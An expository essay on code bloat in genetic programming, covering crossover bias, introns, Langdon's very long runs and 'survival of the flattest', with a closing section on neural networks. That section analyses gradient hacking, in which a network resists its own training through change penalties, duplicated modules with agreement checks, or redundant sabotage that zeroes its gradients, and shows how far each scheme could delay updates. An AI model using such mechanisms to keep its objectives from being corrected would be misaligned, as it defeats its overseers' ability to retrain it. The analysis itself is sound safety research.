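- n is the number of functions in a tree, and Pr{n} is the proportion of the population that has n functions;
- a is the number of inputs that each function takes, so a tree with n functions has an + 1 nodes in total;
- C(an + 1, n) is the number of ways to choose n things out of an + 1;
- p is a constant that depends on a and on the average size μ₀ of the initial programs.

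For functions with two inputs, p works out as

p = (2μ₀ + 1 − √(4μ₀ + 5)) / (4(μ₀ + 1))

The parameter p can be read as the probability that a node is a function when a tree grows at random from its root. A tree with n functions has (a − 1)n + 1 leaves, so the last two factors give the probability of growing one particular shape. The number C(an + 1, n) is the number of possible shapes multiplied by the number of nodes in the tree, so crossover favours each tree in proportion to its size, compared with random growth. The factor 1 − ap makes the proportions sum to 1.

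Suppose the initial population consists of copies of the eleven-node program from the opening section, in which every function has two inputs. Then μ₀ is 11 and p is 1/3, and without selection the population approaches the following mix.

| Program size | Share of population |
|---|---|
| 1 node | 22.2% |
| 3 nodes | 14.8% |
| 5 nodes | 11.0% |
| 7 nodes | 8.5% |
| 9 nodes | 6.8% |
| 11 nodes | 5.6% |
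| 13 to 31 nodes | 24.0% |
| more than 31 nodes | 7.0% |

The average is still 11 nodes, but the most common size is now a single node.

Poli and colleagues derived the formula by assuming that repeated crossover eventually removes every correlation between the parts of a tree. They could prove that the distribution is stable for functions with one input but not in general, so the general formula is a conjecture, though a well-supported one. They ran populations of 100,000 programs for 500 generations without selection, using functions with one to five inputs, and the program sizes closely matched the formula. The average size drifted somewhat by chance, falling from 31 nodes to about 27 in one run with two-input functions. They also numerically applied one generation of crossover to the predicted distribution and got almost the same distribution back, with errors below 0.05 percent in their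 example with two-input functions.

The formula also shows how often crossover recreates the same tiny programs. In a population whose programs average 27 nodes, it produces a particular one-node program about once in 16 attempts, a particular three-node program about once in 89, and a particular five-node program about once in 448. These programs have little chance of solving a nontrivial problem, so testing them again wastes effort.

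### What happens when the tiny programs fail

Stephen Dignum and Riccardo Poli developed this into a theory of bloat in 2007. In a population of four programs with 1, 1, 7 and 15 nodes, the average size is 6. If the two smallest are too simple to compete and the other two are equally fit, the parents of the next generation average 11 nodes. Crossover preserves that average but again produces a range of sizes, including some tiny programs. Selection removes these, and the average rises further.

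The limiting distribution gives an idea of how strong this effect could be. Suppose the population has reached this distribution, programs of one or three nodes never become parents, and all other programs are equally likely to become parents.

| Average size before selection | Programs removed | Average size of parents | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 37% | 16.4 | 49% |
| 29 | 21% | 36.1 | 24% |
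| 109 | 10% | 120.4 | 10% |

The increase in nodes gets larger as programs grow, but the percentage increase falls because crossover produces fewer programs of one or three nodes. These figures probably overstate the growth per generation, since a single round of crossover does not fully restore the spread. But they could understate it if somewhat larger programs are also unfit.

Crossover bias would make programs grow even if every node were active, which fits Luke's result. The explanation also fits Langdon's finding that size-fair crossover slows growth, since swapping branches of similar size produces fewer tiny programs.

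A more distinctive prediction is that selection should cause a larger jump in size if crossover has acted alone for a while first, because crossover has then had time to produce more tiny programs. *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming* (Banzhaf and Bakurov, 2024) reports that Dignum and Poli found more acute bloat when they let crossover spread the population out first. The protection hypothesis does not obviously explain this. Without selection, programs gain nothing from reproducing accurately, so a period of crossover alone should not favor padded programs.

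Poli, McPhee and Vanneschi (2008), in *The impact of population size on code growth in GP*, identified two weaknesses in the crossover bias theory. It assumes that the population is large enough to contain programs of all the relevant sizes, and it does not explain what it means for short programs to be unfit. The second weakness matters more here because short programs are not always less fit than their rivals. In Banzhaf and Bakurov's experiments, the average program size dropped between the random initial population and the next generation. They took this to mean that selection at first favored small programs, which were fitter than most of the large random ones. Langdon's tutorial also lists an early decrease as common. Crossover bias can therefore cause growth only once the population contains programs fitter than the tiny ones, and it should be weaker on problems where very small programs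 score well.

### Controlling the sizes directly

If the spread of sizes drives growth, controlling the spread should stop it. Dignum and Poli introduced a method for this in 2008, called *operator equalisation*. The experimenter sets a target share of the population for each range of sizes. The system then accepts or rejects offspring according to their size, so that the population follows the targets.

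A fixed target stops growth by construction, because the average program size cannot stay above the target's average. This makes the method useful for controlling bloat but a poor test of its cause, since a fixed target would hold sizes down just as well if protection or drift were responsible. A target that shifts towards the sizes with the best scores would allow a better test, because programs could then grow if longer ones did better. If they stayed short and still solved the problem, that would be evidence that the growth in ordinary runs was unnecessary, but not that crossover bias had caused it.

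The main drawback of a fixed target is the computation spent breeding offspring that the system then discards. Suppose the target gives equal shares to the 16 odd sizes from 1 to 31, or 6.25 percent each, and crossover produces the mix of sizes that the formula gives for an average of 11 nodes. Only about 1.1 percent of the offspring have 31 nodes, so the system has to breed about six offspring for each one it keeps to fill the 6.25 percent share for that size. It can count the nodes before it runs a program, so a rejected offspring takes much less computation than a tested one. A target that moves with fitness takes more computation, because the system also has to keep testing sizes that turn out to be poor. Any target can also exclude the size that a good solution needs.

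To stop this growth, the system must reject some of the large offspring as well as the tiny ones, or prevent the lopsided exchanges that produce both. Rejecting only the tiny offspring would not be enough, because selection already does this. In the population with an average of 11 nodes, rejecting every offspring of one or three nodes leaves an average of 16.4, as in the calculation above.

### Measurements on programs and their working parts

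Most of the evidence so far concerns the total size of programs. Banzhaf and Bakurov also measured how much of a program determines its behaviour. They call the whole tree the genotype and the part that produces the output the phenotype. To extract the phenotype, they record the output of every branch on all the training examples and match branches whose outputs are identical. They then replace the largest branch that has a match with its smallest match, and repeat until no matches are left. In `((x / 2) + 3) + 0 * (y + 1)`, the whole tree has the same output as `(x / 2) + 3`, so the procedure reduces eleven nodes to five.

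The experiments evolved programs for five sets of real data, such as the strength of concrete and the heating needs of buildings. They used 100 programs per population, 100 generations and 30 runs, with no limit on depth. The simplified trees never went back into the population, so the measurement did not affect the search.

The full trees grew quickly after the first generation or two. The phenotypes were two to three times smaller and grew much more slowly. Idle code therefore accounted for much of the growth but not all of it. The difference in size is not an exact count of introns, because the procedure also shortens working code that is longer than necessary, such as `x + x + x` where the tree contains `3 * x` elsewhere, and can miss idle code if the tree contains no smaller branch with the same output.

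Nordin and Banzhaf's formula gives shorter active code an advantage, so it does not easily explain growth in the phenotype. Drift and crossover bias do not have this problem, since neither depends on whether code is active or idle. But the programs were also getting better at their tasks, and a more accurate program may need more nodes, so some of the growth may not be bloat.

Banzhaf and Bakurov also made rougher simplifications, in which one branch could replace another if their outputs were close. This reduced the trees to between a tenth and a twentieth of their size. After 40 to 50 generations, a population of 100 programs contained only about 15 to 25 different simplified trees, while in the runs with a lot of mutation almost all the full trees remained distinct. The drift explanation depends on this situation, in which many different programs do nearly the same thing. The results match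 it only approximately, because the rough simplifications made the best programs worse and the number of different exact phenotypes rose after generation 20.

Banzhaf and Bakurov compared runs with a crossover probability of 0.8 and a subtree mutation probability of 0.2 to runs with these values reversed. They expected more bloat with more crossover, but the most surprising result was that trees grew larger with more mutation. They suggest that mutation was the more destructive operator here and that programs grew as protection against it. They cite a similar result from Soule and Heckendorn.

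If crossover bias were the main cause of growth, reducing the crossover rate from 0.8 to 0.2 should have reduced growth, unless mutation replaced the lost effect. Mutation may have done so, because subtree mutation can also cut a program down to almost nothing, and it can lengthen programs directly. Soule and Heckendorn's experiment remains the stronger evidence for protection because the mutations they added could not change a program's size.

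### How the accounts fit together

The theories predict different responses to some changes in the search.

| Change | Protection | Drift | Crossover bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search keeps one program and uses only mutation | no growth | growth, if mutation samples long programs more often | no growth |
| Programs cannot contain idle code | less growth, or none | growth | growth |
| Crossover acts alone before selection begins | no head start | no head start | a larger jump in size |
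| Extra mutations that preserve size | faster growth | no direct effect | no direct effect |

Each theory predicts at least one observed result more naturally than the others do. Programs grew under hill climbing, bloat was worse after a period of crossover alone, and extra mutations sped up growth. However, Soule and Heckendorn's comparison of removed and added branches counts against drift, and crossover bias cannot explain growth in searches without crossover.

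These results conflict only if a single theory has to explain all growth, but larger programs can have more than their share of offspring for several reasons at once. Suppose that 20 percent of a population have one node, 40 percent have 11 and 40 percent have 21, for an average of 13. If selection removes the one-node programs and treats the rest equally, the parents average 16 nodes. Suppose crossover has also damaged half of the 11-node programs but only 40 percent of the 21-node ones, because the longer ones come from parents with more idle code. If selection removes the damaged programs too, the parents average about 16.5 nodes. In this example, crossover bias adds 3 nodes to the average and protection adds about half a node. With other numbers, protection could add more.

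The drift and protection theories both also require that offspring keep their parents' fitness when their behaviour stays the same. Langdon and Poli (1997), in *Genetic Programming Bloat with Dynamic Fitness*, pointed out that artificial evolution usually gives such offspring the same reward as their parents, whereas there may be a penalty in nature for repeating the same behaviour. A large enough penalty would remove the benefit of accurate reproduction and make drift among equivalent programs harder. Crossover bias would still operate, because it requires only that tiny programs do worse than the rest.

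## Very long runs and programs that absorb changes

Most of the tree-based runs described so far lasted a few hundred generations at most, too short to show whether bloat ever ends. Effective fitness sets no upper limit on program size, since each further intron still helps a little. In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, Langdon (2017) let trees evolve for up to 100,000 generations to see what happens later.

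### What the trees looked like

The task was the 6-multiplexer, and a program's fitness was how many of the 64 possible inputs it got right. The available functions were AND, OR, NAND and NOR. Populations had 500 programs. Tournaments of seven selected the parents, and subtree crossover produced every child, with no mutation or elitism. The runs with populations of 500 stopped after 10,000 generations or when a tree reached a million nodes. The runs of 100,000 generations used populations of 50 and had no size limit.

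In a typical run with 500 programs, generation 312 was the first in which every tree solved the problem. No program could score any better after that, but the trees kept growing.

| Generation | Tree size in typical runs |
|---|---|
| 400 | 15,495 nodes in one tree, of which 111 affect its output |
| 500 | 16,831 nodes in one tree, of which 141 affect its output |
| 2,500 | 82,482 nodes on average |
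| 4,000 | from 843 to 328,723 nodes |
| 5,355 | a crossover hits the limit of a million nodes |

The average size also sometimes fell for too long to be explained by chance. Langdon suspected that smaller trees with unusually high effective fitness had appeared, but found no hard evidence of them.

The working code changed much less than the trees' size. In generation 4,000, the code that affected any program's output occupied only 721 positions around the root, and almost all the trees shared the same 82 working nodes. This fits Soule and Heckendorn's conclusion that the top of a tree becomes fixed early. Constants, Langdon's term for branches that returned the same value for all 64 inputs, surrounded the working code. Huge branches of useless code, some with hundreds of thousands of nodes, lay below the constants.

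Evolution can easily build a constant. For example, `AND(D0, NOR(D0, D0))` always returns 0, because the NOR returns the opposite of D0. If this 0 feeds into another AND, the other input to that AND becomes inviable. The code that produces the 0 is only inoperative, since replacing the first `D0` with `D1` would make its output vary.

Constants were nevertheless effective shields in large trees. Langdon examined 500 generations after generation 312. On average, 498 of the 500 children in each generation had changes only in code below a constant, and 1.9 of these fell short of a perfect score. Crossover altered other code in the remaining two children, and an average of 0.8 of these fell short. Crossover below a constant thus did harm about 0.4 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent elsewhere.

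Langdon concluded that inviable code alone could not explain why so few children failed. Luke's ban on inviable code may not have removed every constant, because an OR of several branches is always true if at least one branch is true for each input, even if no single branch is true for all inputs. Constants, like almost-idle code, may therefore have protected Luke's trees.

Langdon also considered whether spare copies of the whole solution protected trees. Between generations 312 and 1,828, about 60 of the 758,500 crossovers should have inserted one entire parent into the other. The resulting trees did not spread, and the average number of complete solutions per tree stayed close to one until much later.

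### How growth could come to an end

Once every parent has a perfect score, selection matters only if crossover breaks some of the children. Producing 500 children takes 1,000 tournaments. A single broken tree takes part in about 14 of them and practically always loses, so it leaves no children.

Broken children tend to be small. In one run, 6,695 children scored below 64 although both parents had perfect scores. In 90 percent of these cases, the parent that supplied the root was smaller than average. The dilution argument predicts this, because working code makes up a larger share of a small tree. Suppose the average tree in a population of 500 has 80,000 nodes, and one child with 20,000 nodes fails. The other 499 trees then average about 120 nodes more than the whole population did, an increase of 0.15 percent. With one such failure per generation, the average would grow 4.5-fold in 1,000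 generations.

In the same data, harmful crossovers tended to remove more code than they added, a sign of removal bias, but this difference was far smaller than the difference in size between the parents of broken children and the average tree. Protection thus seems to have contributed much more to growth at this late stage than removal bias did.

As trees get larger, crossover hits the working code less often. If all N trees in a population have L nodes, k of which are working code, the expected number of hits per generation is

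N · k / L

The working code in the first run averaged 497 nodes. With 500 trees, the formula gives the following.

| Tree size | Expected hits per generation | Chance of a generation without hits |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 16.6 | almost 0 |
| 80,000 | 3.1 | 4% |
| 248,500 | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 78% |

In a generation without broken children, all trees have the same fitness and selection is random. The size equation then predicts no change in the average. The actual average still wanders by chance, with larger steps when the trees are larger. Such a walk tends to lead downwards in the long run. If the average is equally likely to rise or fall by 10 percent, for instance, one rise and one fall leave it 1 percent lower. When the trees have shrunk enough, crossover starts to break them again and selection favours the larger ones. Langdon suggested that the two tendencies balance near

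tree size ≈ population size × size of the working code

which is 500 × 497 = 248,500 nodes in this case.

The runs with 500 programs could not test this well because they stopped as soon as one tree reached a million nodes. For populations of 50, Langdon expected a limit of about 25,000. In all ten of these runs, trees grew and later shrank. The largest tree in each run had between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes, but by the end the average size was between 0.01 and 6 percent of that maximum. Across all the runs and generations, the median of the average tree size was 42,507.

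This is good evidence that bloat can reverse. It supports the formula only loosely, because Langdon did not know the size of the working code in these runs and only two of the ten populations solved the problem. The formula also treats every cut outside the working code as harmless, but in the 500 generations that Langdon measured, such cuts caused 1.9 of the 2.7 failures per generation. If they kept doing harm 0.4 percent of the time, about two children per generation would fail however large the trees became, and selection for size would never fade. Growth can therefore reach a limit only if useless code gets better at absorbing changes as trees grow. The number of failures did tend to fall as the trees got bigger, which suggests that useless code does improve in this way.

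### A million generations of polynomial fitting

Langdon and Banzhaf then used a task with much finer differences in score. Programs had to reproduce x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x² at 48 values of x between −1 and 1, and selection favoured those with the smallest average error. As before, the system used tournaments of seven, with subtree crossover as the only operator. They ran it ten times with 4,000 programs, six times with 500 and eleven times with 48.

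Langdon and Banzhaf fitted curves to tree size between generations 10 and 1,000. The curves give these sizes for the first run at each population size.

| Population | Fitted curve (t = generation) | Generation 10 | Generation 100 | Generation 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 8.65 · t^1.2 | 140 | 2,200 | 34,000 |
| 500 | 1.3 · t^1.56 | 47 | 1,700 | 62,000 |
| 48 | 0.75 · t^1.63 | 32 | 1,400 | 58,000 |

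The run with 4,000 programs ended after 6,370 generations, when a tree hit the limit of 15 million nodes. The run with 500 programs ended after 111,582 generations, at a limit of 400 million nodes. Of the eleven runs with 48 programs, four lasted a million generations and seven ran out of memory. The largest programs had almost 400 million instructions.

On such curves, percentage growth slows over time. With an exponent of 1.2, size increases about 1.2 percent per generation at generation 100 and 0.12 percent at generation 1,000. This slowdown fits the diminishing benefit of introns better than does the exponential growth that Nordin and Banzhaf reported in shorter runs. But the shape of the trees could also explain the slowdown. Evolved trees have roughly the same shape as random ones, whose depth is about √(2π · size). If depth grows by a fixed amount per generation, size will grow with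 the square of time, whatever makes the trees deeper.

The polynomial runs showed no clear end to bloat. The multiplexer allows only 65 different scores, whereas errors on the polynomial can differ by tiny amounts, and even the smallest difference can decide a tournament. In the populations of 4,000, the best score improved between 389 and 3,583 times per run, and every generation contained at least two trees that scored worse than the best.

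In the first run with 500 programs, all the trees had the same fitness in 30 percent of generations. The last improvement came in generation 108,763. In the remaining 2,819 generations, an average of only 0.38 children per generation scored worse than the rest, yet the average tree size doubled. If removing those children caused all the growth, they would only have had to be about a third smaller than average. Fewer than one such child per generation can therefore be enough to sustain growth, so Langdon's balance point is better treated as a rough scale than as an upper limit.

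None of the populations of 48 trees solved the problem. By generation 19, the first population had settled on programs that return about 0.077 whatever x is. Earlier trees had come close to the target at more points, but they died out because their average error was larger. In ten of the eleven runs, trees repeatedly grew beyond 64 million nodes and then collapsed. In the other run, more than 90 percent of the trees had five nodes, and crossover kept reproducing them for a million generations. This shows that programs can persist without padding if crossover copies them accurately enough.

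Langdon and Banzhaf left open whether bloat would eventually stop on problems of this kind. In *Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Genetic Programming* (2022), they described later runs that produced programs of more than two billion instructions. They again saw continued improvement, but found that tree depth limited it. They suggested that deep expressions resist learning because they disperse information.

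### Changes that never reach the output

Many functions discard information about their inputs. If an addition returns 8, its inputs could have been 3 and 5 or 2 and 6. When a change deep in a tree alters a value, the effect has to pass through every function between that point and the root. If any of these functions returns the same result as before, the change has no further effect, which is called *failed disruption propagation*.

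In *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2022) measured how often programs absorb changes. The programs had to produce the first 20 Fibonacci numbers. They could add, subtract and multiply integers, and look up their own answer to an earlier test, getting a default value if that test did not exist. Langdon ran ten populations of 50,000 programs for 1,000 generations and took one tree from each. On each of the 20 tests, he replaced the value at every node, one at a time, with a random 32-bit integer. Of the 9,743,720 replacements, 99.7 percent left the program's answer unchanged. The table shows five of the ten trees.

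| Nodes | Depth | Nodes where a replacement changed any answer | Share of tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 771 | 33 | about 58 | 7.5% |
| 4,347 | 160 | about 63 | 1.4% |
| 23,289 | 220 | about 711 | 3.1% |
| 53,305 | 485 | about 17 | 0.03% |
| 131,159 | 449 | about 159 | 0.12% |

Larger trees did not consistently have more sensitive nodes. In most trees, nearly all of these nodes were within a few levels of the root. Among the other changes, the number still having an effect fell by 18 to 28 percent with each level, and so fell a hundredfold over 14 to 23 levels. Adding 1 to a value instead of replacing it gave almost the same results.

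The computer executed all of this code, but much of it was still idle. Langdon looked at changes whose effects stopped at the same node on all 20 tests. A fifth stopped at a multiplication by zero, so these changes were in inviable code. Nearly all the rest stopped at a lookup that returned its default value before and after the change. Code that computes an invalid test number is inoperative, because a valid number would make the lookup return something else. A random 32-bit integer has less than a one in a hundred million chance of being a valid test number, whereas crossover can easily insert a 1. The results from random replacements may therefore overstate how well this code withstands crossover, although the similar results from adding 1 make a large error less likely.

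Active code can absorb changes too. Langdon found that rounding often stops a change in programs that use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. For example, adding 1 to 16,777,216 in standard 32-bit arithmetic still gives 16,777,216. The branch that supplies the smaller number could matter on other inputs, but small changes to it disappear here.

This robustness can be a by-product of size, as Luke argued for inviable code, and does not have to evolve. In *Dissipative Polynomials*, Langdon, Petke and Clark (2021) sampled large polynomials uniformly instead of breeding them, and changes to these usually had no effect on their values either.

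Failed disruption propagation also makes improvement harder. Most crossover points in a large tree are far from the root, so a change there is unlikely to have any effect. Langdon estimated that the effects of most individual changes become invisible beyond five to seven levels of nesting. For programs that use 32-bit floating-point numbers, Langdon (2023) found that trees with depths of 10 to 100 were the most capable of further improvement.

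The same effect saves computing time, because the system can stop recalculating a child as soon as its values match its parent's. By generation 1,000 of the Fibonacci runs, the system had to evaluate only 2.9 percent of the nodes. Langdon (2022) notes both consequences in *A Trillion Genetic Programming Instructions per Second* and suggests avoiding deep nesting.

Langdon has since extended the long runs to linear programs. In *Open-Ended Evolution with Linear Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2025) evolved programs of up to four million instructions, over as many as 100,000 generations, to predict the Mackey-Glass series, a standard chaotic sequence. Evolution typically still found hundreds of improvements late in the runs. *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming* (Langdon, 2026) reports that long, fit linear programs typically withstand both crossover and mutation.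 But almost all of their instructions lose no information and only move it between registers. Since the programs as a whole do lose information, a small minority of instructions must cause the loss. The explanation for trees, in which a change fades a little at every step, therefore does not apply directly to linear programs.

### Survival of the flattest

Resistance to mutation can outweigh a loss of performance. In 2001, Claus Wilke and colleagues showed this with Avida, a system in which programs copy themselves and compete for processor time. These digital organisms spread if they copy themselves quickly and their copies still work, not because a formula gives them a high score.

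Wilke and colleagues bred two populations from each of 40 ancestors, one at a low mutation rate and one at a rate four times as high. *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* (Comas, Moya and González-Candelas, 2005) gives the rates as 0.5 and 2 mutations per program per replication and the duration as 1,000 generations. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the program that came to dominate at the low rate replicated more than 1.5 times as fast as the one that came to dominate at the high rate. Wilke and colleagues then made the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete in populations of 3,600, at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the advantage switched to the slower program as the mutation rate rose, at between about 0.9 and 3.6 mutations per program, depending on the pair.

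Researchers at Caltech explained the result using a landscape in which height represents replication rate. The faster programs occupy a high, narrow peak, and the slower ones a lower, flatter peak. A mutation moves a program sideways, which lowers it more on the narrow peak.

Suppose the fast program replicates 1.5 times as fast as the slow one, but 80 percent of mutations ruin it, compared with 50 percent for the slow one. With an average of U mutations per copy, the proportion of working copies is e^(−0.8U) for the fast program and e^(−0.5U) for the slow one. Multiplying these proportions by the relative replication rates, 1.5 and 1, gives each program's output of working copies as a multiple of the slow program's output without mutations.

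| Mutations per copy | Fast program | Slow program |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| 1.35 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

Effective fitness has the same structure, since it is a score multiplied by the chance of avoiding damage. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* treats both robustness and replication speed as components of fitness, with robustness mattering more as mutation increases, so "flattest" is not the opposite of "fittest".

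Comas and colleagues repeated the competitions between the 12 pairs and got similar results with the original starting conditions. However, the original experiment had used the same random starting priorities for processor time in every competition between a given pair. When they drew new priorities each time, the switch still occurred, but usually at a higher mutation rate, about 2.0 on average instead of 1.4, and one pair showed no clear pattern.

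In the simulations in *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, populations of replicators on steep peaks beat populations on flat ones in every pairing but one, although the two kinds replicated at similar overall rates. The populations on flat peaks also contained many more parasites, so resistance to mutation was not the only difference.

### Padding and tolerance

A program can lose fewer offspring to harmful changes through *padding*, which makes changes hit active code less often, or through *tolerance*, which makes such hits less harmful. In the formula for effective fitness, padding lowers C_e / C_a, the active share of the program, and tolerance lowers p_d, the probability that a hit does damage.

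Padding helps against a fixed number of cuts because it makes each cut less likely to hit active code, but it doesn't help when each node changes independently. Tolerance of changes to active nodes helps in both cases. For example, a program might have 40 nodes, 20 of them active, with 80 percent of hits on active nodes doing harm.

| Program | Chance of harm from one cut | Average harmful changes at 5% per node |
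|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 0.8 |
| Padded to 80 nodes | 20% | 0.8 |
| Original length, hits half as likely to do harm | 20% | 0.4 |

When each node changes independently, padding that is not perfectly inert can make harmful changes more likely. In the multiplexer tree, 111 of the 15,495 nodes affect the output. If 1 percent of all the nodes changed, and changes did harm as often as crossover did in the converged population, there would be about 0.4 harmful changes among those 111 nodes and about 0.6 among the rest. Changing a single node may do less harm than replacing a branch, but each additional node would still add some risk.

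Langdon's multiplexer trees relied mainly on padding. Avida's slower programs cannot have won simply by being longer, because Avida's mutation applies to each instruction separately as the program copies it. Comas and colleagues also list only one length for each pair, between 54 and 272 instructions. The slower programs may have had fewer vital instructions, or ones that did less damage when they mutated.

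*Evolution of robustness in digital organisms* (2004) describes how programs can evolve tolerance to mutations. In a tightly linked program, one mutation may disable several vital sections, so a second has little left to damage. As programs became more robust, this linkage broke up until mutations had roughly independent effects. The recoding often slowed replication, a penalty that padding does not carry in a system that scores only a program's answers.

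However, a robust program can also occupy a higher peak. *Reducing Epistasis and Pleiotropy Can Avoid the Survival of the Flattest Tragedy* studied model organisms in which several genes could affect the same trait and one gene could affect several traits. Organisms with fewer of these interactions withstood mutation better, so their populations could stay on higher, narrower peaks.

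## Why inert parts do not shield a network from gradient descent

Neural networks, like evolved programs, can contain parts that do nothing. Under plain gradient descent, these idle parts do not keep training from altering the working parts around them, because every parameter receives its own update, whatever else the network contains. The protection hypothesis therefore does not apply to networks trained this way.

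### How a gradient update works

A neural network computes its output from an input and a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. The loss measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. The partial derivative for a parameter is the rate at which the loss rises when that parameter alone increases by a tiny amount. The *gradient* is the list of all these derivatives. As *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains, gradient descent starts from random values and keeps nudging the parameters against the gradient until the loss is low enough or the steps become tiny. If L is the loss and α the step size, each parameter θ changes as follows:

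new θ = old θ − α · ∂L/∂θ

Take a network that predicts w · x + c · v · x, with w = 1, c = 0 and v = 3. For the input x = 1 it predicts 1. If the right answer is 2, the squared-error loss is 1. One step with α = 0.01 has these effects.

| Parameter | Value before | Derivative of the loss | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 1 | −2 | 1.02 |
| c | 0 | −6 | 0.06 |
| v | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The branch c · v · x contributes nothing at first, like the branch `0 * (y + 1)` in the eleven-node program. While c is 0, v is inviable, meaning that changing it cannot affect the output, so its derivative is zero and gradient descent leaves it unchanged. But c is only inoperative, because changing it would affect the output. Gradient descent changes c more than it changes w, because changing c lowers the loss faster, and after one step the branch is in use.

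Now suppose c is fixed at 0 and a thousand more weights sit behind it. Under crossover with a single cut, they would absorb nearly all the changes. Under gradient descent, w still moves to exactly 1.02. Padding gives no protection here for the same reason it gave none in Stevenson's runs with per-instruction mutation, where the risk to each active instruction did not depend on program length. Gradient descent also keeps only one network, so there is no population in which a padded version could outbreed an unpadded one.

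If c is free to move, the branch does affect later updates to w. At the second update, the derivative for w is −1.6 instead of the −1.96 it would be without the branch, because the branch, as an active part, has already corrected some of the error. In the extreme case, no error is left to correct. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that when a network's output is exactly right, every derivative is zero, so the network learns nothing from that example.

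However, a circuit that stays idle on all the training examples can survive training intact. The same paper uses units whose response is flat unless their total input lies between −3/2 and 3/2. When the input is outside that range, the weights leading into the unit do not change in that step. But the idle circuit does not protect an active circuit next to it.

### Penalties for being changed

*Gradient hacking* is the hypothesised case in which part of a network shapes its own training updates to preserve itself. Padding cannot do this, so proposals for gradient hacking rely on the network performing worse when it is changed. In the simplest one, the network checks whether a parameter that encodes its objective has changed, and performs very badly if it has.

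*Extremely naive gradient hacking doesn't work* explains why this fails. If a smooth loss rises at a steady rate as a parameter increases from its current value, it must fall as the parameter decreases. The penalty can begin a little further away, but then it doesn't affect the derivative at the current value, which is all gradient descent uses. Evan Hubinger, the AI safety researcher who introduced the example, said in 2022 that he no longer endorsed it.

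This rules out stopping the first step, but a smooth penalty can still resist the steps that follow. Suppose that training would move θ from 0 to 1, and that the network adds a penalty of strength k:

L = (θ − 1)² + k · θ²

At θ = 0 the derivative is −2 with or without the penalty. But if k is 100, the penalty makes θ settle at 1/101, or about 0.01, instead of 1.

The weakness is that k also depends on parameters. The derivative of the loss with respect to k is θ², which is positive whenever θ has moved from zero, so gradient descent lowers k. When θ is 0.01, this derivative is only 0.0001. With a step size of 0.005, and if k can change only directly, removing the penalty takes about 69 million steps. A real network would have many other ways to weaken the check, so this figure doesn't predict how long removal would take in practice. But it shows that even if gradient descent will eventually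 remove the penalty, it may not do so within a training run.

Such a penalty is also the opposite of an intron, because it is active code that keeps the loss at 0.99 when it could be 0.

### Two copies that have to agree

A more elaborate proposal gives a network two identical copies of a module and a check that ruins the output if the copies disagree. Random mutation would rarely change both copies in the same way, so nearly every change would do damage and selection would keep the module as it was. Gradient descent could still change the module, even though each partial derivative assumes that all other parameters stay fixed.

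It would not be stuck. Let the numbers a and b stand for the two copies, and let the loss be

L = ((a + b)/2 − 1)² + 100(a − b)²

The first term is lowest when the average of the copies is 1, and the second punishes disagreement. Both copies start at 0.

| Change | a | b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One copy moves | 0.1 | 0 | 1.9025 |
| Both copies move | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.81 |

Moving a alone to 0.1 nearly doubles the loss, but the derivative describes much smaller moves. If a alone moves by h, the loss becomes 1 − h + 100.25h². For h = 0.001 this is slightly below 1, because the penalty grows with the square of h and is still negligible. The derivative for a is therefore −1, and by symmetry so is the derivative for b. Gradient descent raises both by the same amount, so the copies stay equal. The same holds for any smooth check that raises the loss least when the copies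 match, because its slope is zero there.

Mutation does worse here mainly because its changes are larger. If a and b change by independent random amounts with a typical size of 0.1, only about one mutation in twelve lowers the loss, and the fraction would be far smaller for modules with many weights. With very small mutations the difference shrinks, because a search that keeps the best of a parent and its mutated offspring then follows the gradient on average, with random movement in other directions.

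The argument does assume that the copies match exactly. Once they differ, the size of the steps matters. Each step multiplies the difference a − b by

1 − 400α

The 400 is the curvature of the loss along a − b, meaning how fast its slope changes in that direction. If α is above 0.005, the difference grows with every step. At α = 0.1 it grows 39-fold and changes sign with each step, so a mismatch of one millionth exceeds 2 after four steps. At α = 0.004 the difference shrinks, but removing 99 percent of the initial error in the average takes about 1,150 steps, compared with 44 for perfectly matched copies at α = 0.1.

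Critics of the argument have made this point, and add that in a real network the line along which the copies agree would probably curve, so every step would move slightly off it. Their opponents reply that a workable check needs some tolerance, because two learned modules never give exactly equal outputs and a check without tolerance would constantly ruin the network's performance. Within the tolerance, disagreement is not penalized, so the steep curvature disappears.

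Duplication can thus delay changes to a module without preventing them. Such delays also occur outside contrived examples. Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, studied training in which a few directions are much steeper than the rest. They describe a late phase in which the gradient settles mostly along the steep directions. In the two-copy example, updates in such a phase would mostly correct differences between the copies and hardly move their average. A method that adjusts for curvature avoids the problem. Newton's method, which divides the slope by the curvature in each direction, would take both copies to 1 in a single step.

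### Failures with a backup

The researcher whose idea had prompted the two-copy argument objected that the argument misread it. The idea involved two separate pieces of sabotage, either of which is enough to make the network fail. It did not involve a dedicated check that compares two modules, because gradient descent would remove one. In a network that tells cats from dogs, for instance, one piece of sabotage might cause a false detection of whiskers and the other a false detection of cat's eyes. On some images of dogs both would act, and weakening either one alone would change nothing because the other would still produce the wrong answer.

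The objection is correct, and the mathematics is different. Let u and v, each between 0 and 1, be the strengths of the two pieces, and let the resulting loss be

L = 1 − (1 − u)(1 − v)

When u and v are both at full strength, 1, the loss is 1. Halving u alone leaves the loss at 1, while halving both lowers it to 0.75. The derivatives for u and v are 1 − v and 1 − u, which are both 0 at this point, so gradient descent changes neither. One reply was that gradient descent would change both together if that helped, as it does with the matched copies. But small steps hardly help here, since lowering both by 0.01 reduces the loss by only 0.0001. When all the derivatives are zero, gradient descent does not find a joint improvement that depends on larger changes.

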